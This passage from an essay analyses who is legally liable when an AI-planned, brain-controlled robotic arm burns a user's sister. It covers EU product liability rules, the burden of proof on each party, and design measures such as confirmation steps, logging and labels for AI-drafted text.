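Others think existing law can cope. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises scholars who assume that AI is too unusual for ordinary liability rules. MedTech Europe's *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies* (2022), an industry paper written before the product rules were revised, claimed that those rules, contract law and tort law already covered personal injury comprehensively. This optimism seems mostly justified for the sister's burn, but less so for the lost ticket money.

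### What each party would have to prove

Suppose one company made the implant and the arm, another supplied the AI that plans the arm's movements, and a clinician set the system up. The sister could use the directive against the two companies. A claim against her brother or the clinician would normally have to be based on fault, and *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* explains that the victim must then prove damage, fault and causation. The EU has no common fault rules for AI. The European Commission proposed some but listed them for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, according to *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*.

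| Party | What the sister would have to prove, besides her injury | How the party could answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | He was careless, and this caused the burn | He took reasonable precautions and never decided to move the arm |
| Maker | The product was defective, and the defect caused the burn | It was safe enough, or nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| AI supplier | The AI was defective, and the defect caused the burn | The AI worked properly, or the fault lay in the maker's overall design or instructions |
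| Clinician | Poor setup, training or warnings caused the burn | The clinician took proper care, and the device failed |

Companies must prove any special defence they rely on. For example, the maker would have to prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be difficult here, because researchers were writing about unintended commands from inner speech and imagined movement in 2025. The legal scholar Parziale warns that this defence can still leave the first victims of an unknown risk without compensation and give manufacturers inconsistent incentives. The directive allows countries to set up or use compensation schemes when victims can't recover money from anyone liable.

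The sister would also get help with technical evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they refuse, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

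If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can then share the cost between themselves. Her brother's carelessness wouldn't reduce what they owe her, and neither would a clause in his contract making users responsible for every command. If the tea had burned him instead, a court could reduce his compensation because of his own fault. A company he sued could also ask the court to make him disclose relevant evidence, which might include his brain recordings. The court would have to limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate.

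The clinician's responsibility is less clear because the profession has not yet settled how to use AI. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* argues that, in the meantime, doctors must meet an objective standard of care and tell patients in detail about the risks of new methods, but that they do not guarantee a device will work. A hospital that substantially changed the decoder outside the maker's control could itself become a manufacturer.

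In the United States, a maker that followed FDA requirements may be protected from some lawsuits, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *My Subconscious Made Me Do It*. The extent of this protection depends partly on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. If a suit can proceed, the design is an obvious thing to challenge. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes claims that an AI system's maker could have designed it to slow down or escalate before giving advice. A lawyer could make the same argument about a brain-controlled arm that didn't pause before moving hot tea towards someone.

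### Designing the system so that people can assign responsibility

A confirmation step would separate thinking about an action from deciding to take it. Suppose the decoder treats one in 100 considered actions as a command, and the man confirms an unwanted action by mistake one time in 50. If the two errors are independent, only one considered action in 5,000 would go ahead by mistake. They might not be independent if the same decoder reads the confirmation, because someone imagining how a conversation will go may also imagine saying "yes". Confirming with a glance at a button or a movement of the jaw would be safer.

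As with an agent's clicks, the arm should require the person's approval only before risky steps, such as moving hot liquids. The record would then also include what the person approved.

A veto takes less effort, because the system announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless the person objects. A two-second pause might have saved the sister's hand. But silence is weaker evidence of approval than a confirmation. The man was looking at his sister, so he might have missed a warning light on the arm. His silence is evidence of his responsibility only if the system can show that he could have noticed the warning and had time to respond.

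Records of the brain signal, the decoder's output and the AI's commands would let engineers run the causal tests on a disputed action. Under the directive, people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with an outer limit of ten years. A company that deletes its logs after a month may destroy the evidence before anyone makes a claim.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, so it may reward a maker for keeping poor records or never recording the decoder's output. A separate duty to keep logs would help. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lists logging among the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices, though not all of the Act's obligations apply yet. The device could store the logs locally in encrypted form and release them only with the user's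 consent or by court order.

For text, a label could show how the words were produced. Bradford Smith accepted responsibility for replies that Grok had drafted, but his readers couldn't tell which words were his until he explained. A useful label would show whether a decoder produced the text from the person's attempted speech, an AI drafted it, or the person read and approved it. More than one of these could apply to the same message. If someone relied on a promise in an AI-drafted message, the label "approved" would matter more than "drafted", because it would show that the person had adopted the promise.
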